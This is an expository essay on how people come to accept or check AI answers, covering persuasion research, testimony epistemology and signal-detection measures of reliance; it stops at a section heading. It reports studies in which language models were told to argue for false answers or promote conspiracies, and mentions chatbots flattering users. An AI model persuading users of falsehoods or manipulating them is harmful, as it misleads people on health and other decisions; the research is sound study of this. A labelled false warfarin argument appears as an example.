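# Persuasion and Verification: How People Come to Accept or Check What AI Systems Tell Them

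## How a person comes to agree with an AI answer

People ask AI assistants about health, money, law and work, and they accept many of the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 count of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and most of those users' messages ask for information or practical guidance. A user who accepts an answer may have checked it, found the reasoning convincing, or simply trusted the system. Psychologists studied these habits in conversations between people, and in people working with machines, long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

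Three people on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might each ask an AI assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The assistant clearly and confidently says no, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. It explains that ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hinders platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. All three people agree. Ruth reads the leaflet in her warfarin box and finds the same warning. Tom reads nothing further because the explanation makes sense to him. Paula skips the explanation and takes the assistant's word because it has served her well before.

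Agreement means that a user's final answer or belief matches what the AI system said, for whatever reason. A survey that recorded only final answers would therefore count these three as identical. Ruth agreed because she verified, or checked, the claim, meaning that she tested it against something other than the assertion itself. Users can check a claim against a leaflet, a calculation or their own knowledge, so a pharmacist who remembered the interaction from her training would also be verifying.

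Tom's case is persuasion, which is when a message changes someone's belief, whether the message is true or false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which works openly through evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which works covertly through weaknesses in how people decide. Jones and Bergen admit that the line between them may not be sharp, since a persuader can mislead by carefully selecting true facts. Paula's case is deference, because she accepted the claim based on who or what made it, without weighing the reasons. All three users are right about the ibuprofen, but philosophers disagree about whether Ruth is any better off for having checked.

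If the assistant had said just as smoothly that the two drugs are safe together, Ruth's leaflet would have contradicted it. Paula would have accepted the answer, and Tom might have too, if the explanation had been good enough. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Jones and colleagues give examples of both from their experiments, in which a chatbot argued with participants about reasoning questions. One participant kept a wrong answer even though the chatbot had correctly explained the right one. Another gave up a right answer because the chatbot, after being correct four times in a row, argued for a wrong one.

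Calibration is the match between how far a user trusts a system and how often the system is right. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions. If an assistant gets 90 of 100 drug questions right and a user accepts 90 of its answers, picked at random, her trust matches its record exactly. But on average she accepts nine of the ten wrong answers and rejects nine of the ninety right ones. Her discrimination, meaning how much more often she accepts right answers than wrong ones, is zero. To do better, she needs some way to tell which answers are wrong. Psychologists disagree about how people identify false claims they hear, and how often they succeed.

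### Weighing arguments or relying on cues

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced conflicting results. An expert source sometimes made a message more convincing, sometimes made no difference and sometimes backfired. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, tried to reconcile such findings. Elaboration is their word for careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. How much of it a person does depends on her motivation (whether the issue affects her, for instance) and her ability, which includes what she already knows and whether anything distracts her. They describe two routes to persuasion, which are the ends of a continuum. With plenty of both motivation and ability, she takes the "central route" and judges the arguments. If either is lacking, she tends towards the "peripheral route" and relies on simple cues, such as an expert's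 name, an attractive speaker or a long list of points.

In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman had 145 students at the University of Missouri listen to a recording in favour of a compulsory exam before graduation. Half the students believed the exam might be introduced the following year, and the other half believed it would be introduced in ten years, after they had left. The experimenters attributed the recording either to a class at a local high school or to a national commission led by a Princeton professor. The recording gave eight arguments, either strong ones that used statistics and data or weak ones that relied mostly on quotations, opinions and anecdotes. Argument quality had a larger effect on students who might have to sit the exam than on those who would not. The source's expertise made a significant difference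 only to the students who would not have to sit it.

The experimenters also asked how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The label "expert" raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6, so good arguments increased the speaker's apparent expertise more than the label did. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, a later study of message sources, describes how a source's reputation can also bias the way people weigh its arguments, besides swaying them directly. Tom and Paula are therefore more alike than they seem. A clear explanation may lead Tom to think the assistant is competent, and his opinion of the assistant may lead him to judge the explanation more favorably.

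A person can take the central route without checking anything. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a citizen who hears the Treasury Secretary propose a tax reform. At one extreme, he goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his taxes under the new rules. At the other, he backs the plan because he finds the Secretary credible. Ruth belongs at the first extreme. Tom also belongs towards that end if he thought hard about the explanation, though he consulted nothing. The model distinguishes Paula from the other two much better than it distinguishes Tom from Ruth.

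A "strong" argument doesn't have to be sound. Petty and his colleagues pretested arguments and classed as strong the ones that drew mostly favourable thoughts from readers. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's objection that strong arguments, defined this way, must persuade careful readers better than weak ones, so an experiment in which they didn't would only show that the experimenter had chosen the wrong arguments. The definition also creates a more practical problem for questions of fact, because a false account of how two drugs interact can draw favourable thoughts from readers who don't know pharmacology.

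Under Petty and Cacioppo's model, a reader with little at stake will judge a fluent AI answer by cues, probably including its polish and confidence. High stakes can motivate a reader to judge the answer more carefully, but they say that a motivated person who lacks the ability to do so may have to rely on cues such as the source's credibility. Most patients on warfarin are in that position. Petty and Cacioppo also hold that beliefs formed by the central route last longer and resist counterargument better. If that is true, and the assistant was wrong, Tom would be harder to correct than Paula.

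Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that there are two routes to persuasion. They treated an expert's endorsement and an argument as two kinds of evidence that people reason from in the same way. This is a fair point about Paula, because her trust in an assistant with a good record is a bit like an inference. Whether that trust is justified depends on whether the record is really good and whether it covers drug interactions.

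### Filtering the source and the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) observe that people depend heavily on what others tell them, and that communication is everywhere and mostly beneficial, even though others often stand to gain by misleading them. They conclude that people must have mental mechanisms that constantly filter what they hear. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each keeps an eye on the others, mostly without noticing.

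Part of this vigilance concerns the source. A reliable informant must be competent enough to have the information and benevolent enough to want to share it. The rest concerns the content. Listeners bring related beliefs to mind to understand a sentence, and Sperber and colleagues argue that they can use the same beliefs to test whether the sentence is true with little extra effort. If the sentence conflicts with those beliefs, a listener who thinks little of the source rejects the new claim, while one who respects the source and held the old belief loosely gives up the old belief. A listener who is confident in both has to think more carefully.

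Checking an answer against the few beliefs already activated by understanding it takes little effort, but it can only catch conflicts with those beliefs. A user who has taken ibuprofen with warfarin for years will notice a conflict when the assistant warns against it. If the user knows nothing about either drug, a coherent false answer will pass this check as easily as a true one.

Agreement then depends on whether the person trusts the source. Sperber and colleagues think that between people dishonesty is a bigger danger than error, since other people are wrong no more often than we are. Software has no obvious reason to lie, so it may seem benevolent, but it can be wrong without any motive. Jones and Bergen describe how language models produce false statements, known as hallucinations, because nothing ties their output closely enough to the facts. *The Siren Song of LLMs (2025)*, a study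 of how users react to manipulative chatbot behaviour, found a few participants who readily trusted AI. One regarded a possibly biased suggestion as objective fact that left no room for deception. Another, who rated their own knowledge of AI at one out of five, responded to excessive flattery with "I would immediately assume that the AI is right". Both remarks are clear examples of deference, but they can't show how common the attitude is.

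### Belief first, doubt on a trigger

Timothy Levine, who studies lying, thinks that people are much less watchful than this. In his truth-default theory, which he first set out at article length in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), people believe what others tell them and don't consider doubting it until something prompts them to. Levine does not regard this as a defect, because most people are honest most of the time, so belief is usually correct, and conversation would hardly work without it. But it also lets good liars go undetected. His favourite illustration, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is that participants in experiments almost never suspect a confederate, a research assistant who poses as a fellow participant.

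In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a short statement of the theory on his own website, Levine credits the psychologist Daniel Gilbert as an influence. Gilbert's team showed people sentences about the supposed meanings of Hopi words, each followed by the signal "true" or "false", and distracted them during some of the signals. Distraction led people to remember false sentences as true, as one would expect if the mind accepts a statement first and rejects it afterwards. Sperber and colleagues are not convinced, because nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Hopi word meant. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as one about whether a man is a good father, the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could notice a reason for doubt if they weren't already looking for one.

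That last objection is a good one, but Levine's experiments with confederates are hard to reconcile with vigilance that has much effect. Perhaps vigilance is always active but not very sensitive. Behaviour may not settle the question. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with another rival, which holds that people adapt their judgements to whatever information they have. It finds that the two theories often predict the same behaviour from quite different mental processes.

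Levine's theory implies that readers will accept a fluent AI answer unless something makes them suspicious, such as an absurd detail or a contradiction with an earlier reply. Smooth prose contains few such triggers. *Eroding the Truth-Default (2026)* applies the theory to AI text and describes a "Fluency Trap", in which readers judge where a text came from by its detail and fluency instead of by verified information about its source. Whether these cues also make a text more believable is a separate question that requires experiments to answer.

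Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at spotting lies and worse at recognising truths, and that the gains and losses roughly cancel out. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" might likewise reduce overreliance and increase underreliance, without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In his account, people do better when they consider whether a statement is plausible and whether it fits facts they know or can look up, as Ruth did with the leaflet. Levine's evidence comes from people lying to people, so applying it to machines that err without lying is an extrapolation.

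### From cockpit warnings to conversation

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the name automation bias to the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. With colleagues they studied professional pilots in flight simulators and distinguished errors of omission, where a pilot misses a problem because the automation doesn't flag it, from errors of commission, where a pilot follows an automated prompt even though other instruments contradict it. Errors of commission are overreliance in the sense used here, and pilots made them with the means to check in front of them. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley also stressed the opposite failure, which they called disuse, where operators neglect or switch off automation that would have helped them.

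Later research on computer advice found the same two errors. Jones and colleagues recount that people in some experiments trusted algorithms less than was reasonable, which researchers called algorithm aversion, while people in others trusted them too much, which researchers called algorithm appreciation. The advice in these studies usually took a narrow form, such as a choice between two options or a fixed block of text, so users could accept or reject it but couldn't ask questions.

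Unlike a warning light, a chatbot can give reasons and answer doubts about them. Suppose Tom objects that he took ibuprofen last month and came to no harm. The assistant can reply that a stomach bleed may begin without symptoms, and then ask whether he has been bruising easily. Sperber and colleagues point out that vigilance gives a persuader an opportunity, because someone who won't accept a claim on trust may still accept it once a speaker reminds him of things he already believes and shows that they support it. If Tom has been bruising easily, he has evidence from outside the conversation, so his agreement involves a little verification, although the assistant chose which evidence he should look at.

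The same exchange can also replace a check. Tom's doubt might have led him to read the leaflet, but instead he got a reply from the system he doubted. Unless he tests that reply against something else, he has a fuller explanation but hasn't verified the claim any further. An explanation can be wrong even when the claim is right. In one conversation from Jones and colleagues, a human adviser defended a correct answer with mistaken reasoning, and the participant came to accept the answer.

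They also found in their experiments that a conversation with a language model was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the model's chosen answer. Jones and Bergen suggest several reasons why such systems might argue well. A model's training data includes obscure theories and the standard replies to them. The model can ask questions, fit its case to the answers, and save an argument for the right moment. It also doesn't face the social consequences that make people reluctant to keep defending a weak position. None of these abilities requires the claim to be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which conversations with language models substantially lowered belief in conspiracy theories when the experimenters told the models to argue against them, and substantially raised it when they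 told the models to argue in favour.

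## Whether agreement by checking differs from agreement by persuasion

Ruth, Tom and Paula all believe, correctly, that ibuprofen is dangerous to take with warfarin. One way to see whether they differ in a way that matters is to ask whether each would still have agreed if the claim had been false and the assistant had argued for it equally well. Anyone who would have agreed is right only because the assistant was right.

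"Equally well" has to mean as clearly, fully and confidently. If it meant "with equally sound reasons", nobody could apply the test, because a sound argument in the logician's sense never has a false conclusion. The case for a false claim will usually contain a bad step or leave something out, and a reader who would have noticed the flaw passes the test.

### Sensitivity to the truth

The test adapts an idea from the theory of knowledge. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1981) held that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it tracks the truth. Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020) gives a first version of his account, in which a person S knows that p if and only if four conditions hold:

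1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity. Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find earlier versions of it in work from the 1970s by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman.

Nozick saw that the condition needed a repair. Suppose a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, he would have stayed at home and the family would have told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. But she knows he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, S knows p through a method M only if S would not have believed p through M had p been false. The grandmother meets this condition because, if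 the boy had been ill, she would have seen it by looking at him. Likewise, if Ruth would have taken the assistant's word without a leaflet, the test is still what she would have believed from reading the leaflet had the assistant been wrong.

Nozick's condition and the counterfactual test can give different results for the same person. Under Nozick's condition, we change the fact and let everything else change with it. If ibuprofen were harmless with warfarin, medical texts would say so, and an assistant trained on them would probably have told Paula the same, so her belief may well be sensitive. Under the counterfactual test, the assistant argues for the false claim regardless, so its reliability no longer helps Paula and the result depends only on what she contributes herself.

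Some claims, such as that 17 times 24 is 408, could not have been false. For these, the question becomes whether the user would have accepted a wrong answer, such as 418, if the assistant had argued for it. Researchers use a similar approach for questions of fact, having assistants argue for right and wrong answers and comparing how often people accept each.

### Four ways to agree

Paula fails the test even though she defers to a reliable system. If the assistant is right about 99 drug interactions in 100, she is right about the same 99, and nothing she does will catch the one error. Whether she meets Nozick's condition depends on how one describes her method. If her method is believing this assistant about well-known drug interactions, it might have led her to the truth whether or not the drugs interacted. But if it is believing whatever AI assistants tell her, it covers many topics on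 which it would not have led her to the truth. In discussing scepticism, Nozick remarks that the links between a fact and a belief can sometimes produce the belief without the fact. In Paula's case, the links are medical texts, the assistant's training and the answer on her screen, and a hallucinated answer can produce a belief without any fact to support it.

The reasons that persuaded Tom were sound. But the assistant could instead have told him that the two drugs don't interfere with each other, because ibuprofen leaves the body within a day and warfarin works differently, by reducing the liver's supply of working clotting factors. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is dangerously wrong. A pharmacist would immediately ask about platelets and the stomach lining. Tom probably wouldn't, and in that case he was lucky that the explanation he received was sound. If he had the pharmacist's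 knowledge, he would pass the test on the same explanation.

Now suppose that Ruth had no leaflet and checked the answer on a web page, which someone had generated with the same assistant. She has gone to the trouble of looking something up, but if the assistant's claim had been false, the page would have contained the same falsehood. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a proof that such a check is worthless. Let H be the claim, X the event that the assistant asserts it, and Y the event that the second source asserts it too. The two assertions together multiply the odds that H is true by

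P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

If Ruth starts at even odds, and the assistant is nine times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, its answer takes her to 9 to 1, or 90%. Agreement from a second source that is equally good and fully independent would take her to 81 to 1, or about 99%. A page that always copies the assistant would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and she stays at 90%. A source that repeats only 80% of the assistant's claims also adds nothing if it repeats them at the same rate whether they are true or false. Goldman calls this kind of source a "non-discriminating reflector", and gives the examples of a guru's slavish followers and people who pass on a rumour.

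In *When experts disagree*, David Coady rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing if they aren't independent. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he finds the guru and rumour examples unconvincing. His objection matters for judging human experts, who seldom copy one another blindly. But if a page would have repeated the assistant's answer whether or not it was true, the probability of finding the answer there is the same in both cases, so Goldman's argument holds and the page adds no evidence. Ruth would have read the same assertion twice without verifying it. She might have no way of knowing this, and would probably feel as reassured as if she had read the leaflet.

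The real Ruth, with her real leaflet, passes with a qualification, because the assistant's training text probably included leaflets like hers and the two sources therefore aren't fully independent. She could have used the leaflet to catch anything the assistant had garbled or invented, but if medical opinion about the interaction were wrong, both sources would be wrong. Goldman requires only partial independence, meaning that the second source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. He also allows a second opinion that starts from the first, if the second person looks for objections the first hadn't considered and would have changed their mind if one had held up. Asking another assistant to find fault with an answer could therefore be a real check, but only if that assistant would have found a fault had there been one.

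### Why deference might be enough

Ruth still had to trust whoever wrote the leaflet, because she had run no trials of warfarin herself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that much of what anyone believes rests on this kind of trust. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

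Hardwig justifies these beliefs by arguing that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe the claim. He considers her belief rational even if she has never done the research, could not do it, and does not understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could examine a smaller share of what was known.

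Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places divided up the analysis, which was based on 47 rare events out of about 300,000. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that if anyone knows the paper's result, then either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows it but no single member does.

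Hardwig goes further and holds that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and then make his own diagnosis. He can raise objections, but he should let the expert decide whether they are any good. He can also ask other doctors about his doctor, though Hardwig points out that this only leaves his reliance on experts "extended and refined". The same is true of Ruth. She still relied on trust, but her leaflet gave her a second party to trust, one that would probably not have made the assistant's mistakes.

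Hardwig's formula protects Paula less than it seems to. She needs good reasons to believe that somebody has done the relevant research and that the assistant is passing that research on to her. The assistant's record of helpful recipes and well-written emails is not a good reason to believe either. Hardwig's rule about objections is also risky with a chatbot, because it would leave the chatbot to judge every doubt about its own expertise.

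The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked less of the hearer. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review essay on his book, says he emphasises that people have no criteria for accepting testimony and that everyone trusts it largely without discrimination. Goldman groups him with Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that an assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it even if she knows nothing about the speaker. On this view Paula is entitled to accept the answer unless she has a stronger reason not to. Goldman thinks people are drawn to the view partly out of despair at the alternative, which is to prove from one's own observations that other people are generally reliable. No one seems to have observed enough to do that, since most of what they would use as proof also came from other people.

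Goldman leaves open whether people can gather real evidence that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. A small child, for example, hears people talk about the cat or the toy under the piano and can see that they are looking at it. A user who reads an AI assistant's fluent sentences about warfarin cannot gather evidence this way, because she cannot see what connects them to the drug.

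### Why the hearer might need grounds

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that because people know that speakers lie and make honest mistakes, and on some subjects do so often, a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is trustworthy on the subject. She concedes that nobody could prove testimony reliable in general, because children have to trust uncritically before they can learn a language or much about the world. But a hearer needs only enough evidence about one speaker and one statement. The hearer may start the assessment by presuming that the speaker is trustworthy, as long as she stays alert to signs that he isn't.

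Fricker defines a trustworthy speaker as one who is sincere and competent, where competent means that if she sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true. This counterfactual is about the speaker, whereas the counterfactual test is about the hearer, so an assistant can be highly competent about drug interactions even if Paula would accept anything it told her. Fricker doesn't require the hearer to test the drug claim itself, but does require her to notice when this speaker is a bad source for it.

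Michaelian (2009), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues that people mostly can't tell whether a speaker is honest by monitoring them. Fricker expects liars' manner to give them away fairly often, but three reviews of research on lie detection put people's average accuracy at between 54% and 57%, where guessing would give about 50%. Michaelian concludes that watching for signs of dishonesty works about as well as blind trust. He accepts Fricker's argument that hearers need grounds for trusting a speaker, but denies that monitoring usually supplies them. He is only moderately pessimistic, however, because people outside the laboratory have other ways of discovering lies.

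Michaelian grants that hearers can often judge competence from what they already know about a speaker, and competence is the more pressing worry with an assistant. But the assistant's manner is a poor guide to competence too. It can give a false answer in the same even tone as a true one, so Paula needs evidence about the assistant from outside the answer.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to choose between disagreeing experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified judges think of them, their interests and biases, and their past records. A user can look for the same evidence about an assistant, with some adjustment. Counting how many assistants agree can mislead, because they may have learned from the same text. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of cancer drug research in which 38% of studies with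 nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A user might reasonably wonder who profits when an assistant recommends a product.

Goldman suspects that past records are the best evidence, but a layperson can only use them if she can find out which past answers were right. He answers that many claims become checkable with time. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can check by looking up. A user can check an assistant's directions to a pharmacy within the hour by following them, but may never get such a clear check on its advice about drug interactions, because many people who take a risky combination come to no harm.

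Learning more about a source can also remove a reason to trust it. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, if an assistant tells a user that nothing in her medical record rules out ibuprofen, she should stop relying on that claim once she learns that the assistant has no access to the record.

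Fricker and Goldman have the better case here. Even Hardwig requires good reasons for thinking that an expert knows, and the strongest argument for a default right to trust is that children need it to learn from the people around them. An adult using a chatbot doesn't have that need. Fricker and Goldman's view still allows a great deal of deference. Someone who knows that independent evaluators have found an assistant highly accurate on common drug interactions can rationally accept its answer unchecked. She will still fail the counterfactual test, which does her no harm when the answer is true. But she will also accept false answers at whatever rate the assistant produces them, so checking is most valuable where a single error would do serious harm.

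### Following an argument as a partial check

One could object that Tom did check. He followed the explanation step by step and would have noticed a contradiction, so perhaps persuasion by argument is a kind of verification.

For some claims this is right. If an assistant proves that the sum of two odd numbers is always even, a reader who follows the proof needs nothing else, because she can check every step herself. She would have rejected a proof that the sum is odd. The brain-teasers that some experimenters use are similar, since a participant can often check the chatbot's whole argument in her head.

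Most practical answers mix steps like these with facts. Suppose an assistant compares two loans of $10,000 over three years, both with simple interest. The first charges 6% a year and no fee, so it costs $1,800. The second charges 5% a year and a $200 fee, so it costs $1,700, and the assistant recommends it. A user can redo these sums and catch any mistake in the arithmetic. But if the fee is really $400, the second loan costs $1,900 and the recommendation is wrong, and redoing the sums would not reveal the error. She has verified that the conclusion follows from the figures but has taken the figures on trust, and she would still have to look up the fee.

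Goldman's terms help draw this line. "Exoteric" statements are those whose truth a layperson can establish for herself, while "esoteric" statements are accessible only to experts. A layperson has what he calls direct justification when she can see that an argument's premises are true and that they support its conclusion. Expert arguments seldom allow this, because many of their premises are esoteric and a layperson often can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Tom can follow the idea that a drug which hinders platelets might make bleeding worse, but he can't judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

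Testing every premise wouldn't always protect the reader from a false conclusion. In the false argument about warfarin, he could have looked up how long ibuprofen lasts and how warfarin works and found both claims correct. The argument fails because of what it leaves out, and a reader can notice the omission only if he already knows about platelets or finds a source that the assistant didn't choose. Following an argument lets him verify the steps he can test, but the conclusion remains as uncertain as the weakest part he can't test.

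Arguments can also persuade indirectly. Goldman describes a listener who can't evaluate two experts' points but sees that one answers every objection while the other has no reply. The listener may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification and warns that it is delicate, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. If Tom thought "it explains this so well that it must know", he was deferring, much as Paula was, and treating the explanation as a credential. Few conversations with an assistant give even this much evidence, since no rival expert is there to challenge it.

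### Durability, confidence and reasons

A researcher might hope to recognise verified beliefs by how long they last, how confidently people hold them, or how well people can explain them. Plato suggested something similar in the *Meno*. Socrates observes there that a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there as well as knowledge does, but he says knowledge is worth more because people tend to lose true opinions unless they work out why they are true.

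A false belief can have all of these features. Suppose Dan, who also takes warfarin, reads the argument that ibuprofen is safe with it. He thinks it over carefully, finds no flaw and accepts it. When his sister asks, he confidently explains that ibuprofen stays active for about half a day and what part the liver plays. Because he thought the argument through, Petty and Cacioppo would expect his belief to be hard to shift, even though the argument was bad. Dan then takes ibuprofen for a week without harm, which makes him more certain. A year later he still holds the false belief just as firmly.

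Ruth, meanwhile, may have forgotten the leaflet and remember only that she shouldn't take ibuprofen. If someone asked her why, she would say something vague about bleeding. In an interview about their reasons, Dan would seem to be the one who had checked. A good explanation is still useful because other people can examine it and find mistakes, as a pharmacist could with Dan's. But to find out whether either of them verified anything, a researcher would have to know what they consulted at the time, or see what each accepts when an assistant argues for something false.

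## Measuring the difference in experiments

A count of how often people agree with an assistant can't show whether they checked its answers, or that those who didn't check were foolish. If Paula asks an assistant 100 questions about medicines and accepts every answer, and the assistant is right on 95, she gets 95 right with almost no effort. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI is that following the advice is usually rational. When the advice is good, someone who stops thinking for herself may just be dividing the labour efficiently. Sensible deference and careless acceptance look the same as long as the assistant is right, so experimenters have to control when it is wrong.

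### Deciding when the assistant is wrong

One method is to randomise which answers are correct. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer with each. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random. For example, one question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and some participants saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, while others saw Asian elephants. Because each question appeared with both answers, differences in difficulty between questions couldn't explain why people accepted right answers more often. The experimenters also gave the right and wrong answers a similar structure, to keep participants from spotting the wrong ones by their form.

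In a conversation, the experimenter can instead assign the assistant a side. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to argue as effectively as possible for one answer to a two-option question, and explicitly allowed it to give false information. They could then compare how often people adopted true and false answers. The difference measures both the persuader's truth advantage and the user's discrimination. However, a model instructed to argue for a falsehood may write differently from one that is mistaken, and users might notice one kind of error more easily than the other.

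A third method is to pick questions that the AI gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because they expected few texts to mention them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Three more advanced models often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. The experiments can therefore show what people do with bad advice, but not how often assistants give it.

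Marcoccia and colleagues found that access to this advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say "I don't know". They argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know that, and someone who expected the assistant to know about films as well as it knows about most things could reasonably have followed it. The experiment is useful for measuring the harm of deferring when the assistant is wrong, but it doesn't show that the participants were unreasonable to defer. Because the assistant gave almost no right answers, the experiment also can't distinguish a person who spotted the errors from one who rejects everything an AI tells her.

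### Separating judgement from willingness

An experiment with both right and wrong answers gives two rates for each user. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers the user accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers the user accepts. F measures overreliance and 1 − H measures underreliance. Discrimination is H − F, which is zero for someone who accepts everything or rejects everything.

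Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analyse such rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like hearing a faint tone in noise. Imagine that each answer strikes the user as more or less plausible, and that she accepts it if its plausibility passes some threshold. Right answers seem more plausible on average, but some wrong ones seem plausible too. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

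d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means she can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means she tends to accept answers, and a positive c means she tends to reject them. The formulas assume that plausibility varies equally among right and wrong answers, which a single pair of rates can't confirm.

Consider two users who answer two-option questions, so that anyone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. User A accepts 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Since z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.90) is 1.282, her d′ is about 0.36 and her c about −1.46. User B accepts 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right with probability p, either user's accuracy is

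p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, A scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 90% | 30% |
| Discrimination (H − F) | 5 points | 60 points |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.36 | 1.81 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.46 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy, assistant right 80% of the time | 78% | 86% |
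| Accuracy, assistant right 95% of the time | 90.75% | 89% |

B does much better than A with the weaker assistant, but A does better once the assistant is right more than about 92% of the time. The better assistant gets 950 of 1,000 answers right. B catches 35 of the 50 wrong answers and A catches only five, but B also rejects 95 right ones. Both would have scored higher, at 95%, if they had accepted everything, as Paula does.

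When the AI is right 95% of the time, B's weakness is her criterion. With the same d′, she would do best to accept about 99% of right answers and 77% of wrong ones, which would make her decisions correct 95.6% of the time. The difference between those two rates is only about 23 points, compared with 60 before, although her ability to tell right from wrong answers hasn't changed. Researchers therefore often report d′ as well as the simple difference.

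*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) measures how much each of the same two problems lowers people's results. It compares those results with the payoff that a perfectly rational decision-maker would expect from the same task, then divides the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell situations apart.

A person can therefore have high overall accuracy while almost completely failing to tell correct answers from errors. If a company improved its assistant from 80% to 95% accuracy, A's accuracy would rise by nearly 13 points without any change in her judgement, and she would still accept nine out of ten errors. This assumes that her acceptance rates stay the same, but in practice she might notice the improvement and accept even more.

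Scores designed to measure appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice also didn't differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper rightly warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

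Scores for individual people are often very rough. If a participant accepts all three right answers and rejects all three wrong ones, H is 1, F is 0 and d′ is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which used d′ to study whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, describes a common correction for rates of 0 or 1, which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of trials. This participant's rates then become 3.5/4 and 0.5/4, and her d′ is 2.3. If she had wrongly rejected one right answer, her d′ would have been about 1.6.

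### Allowing for what people already thought

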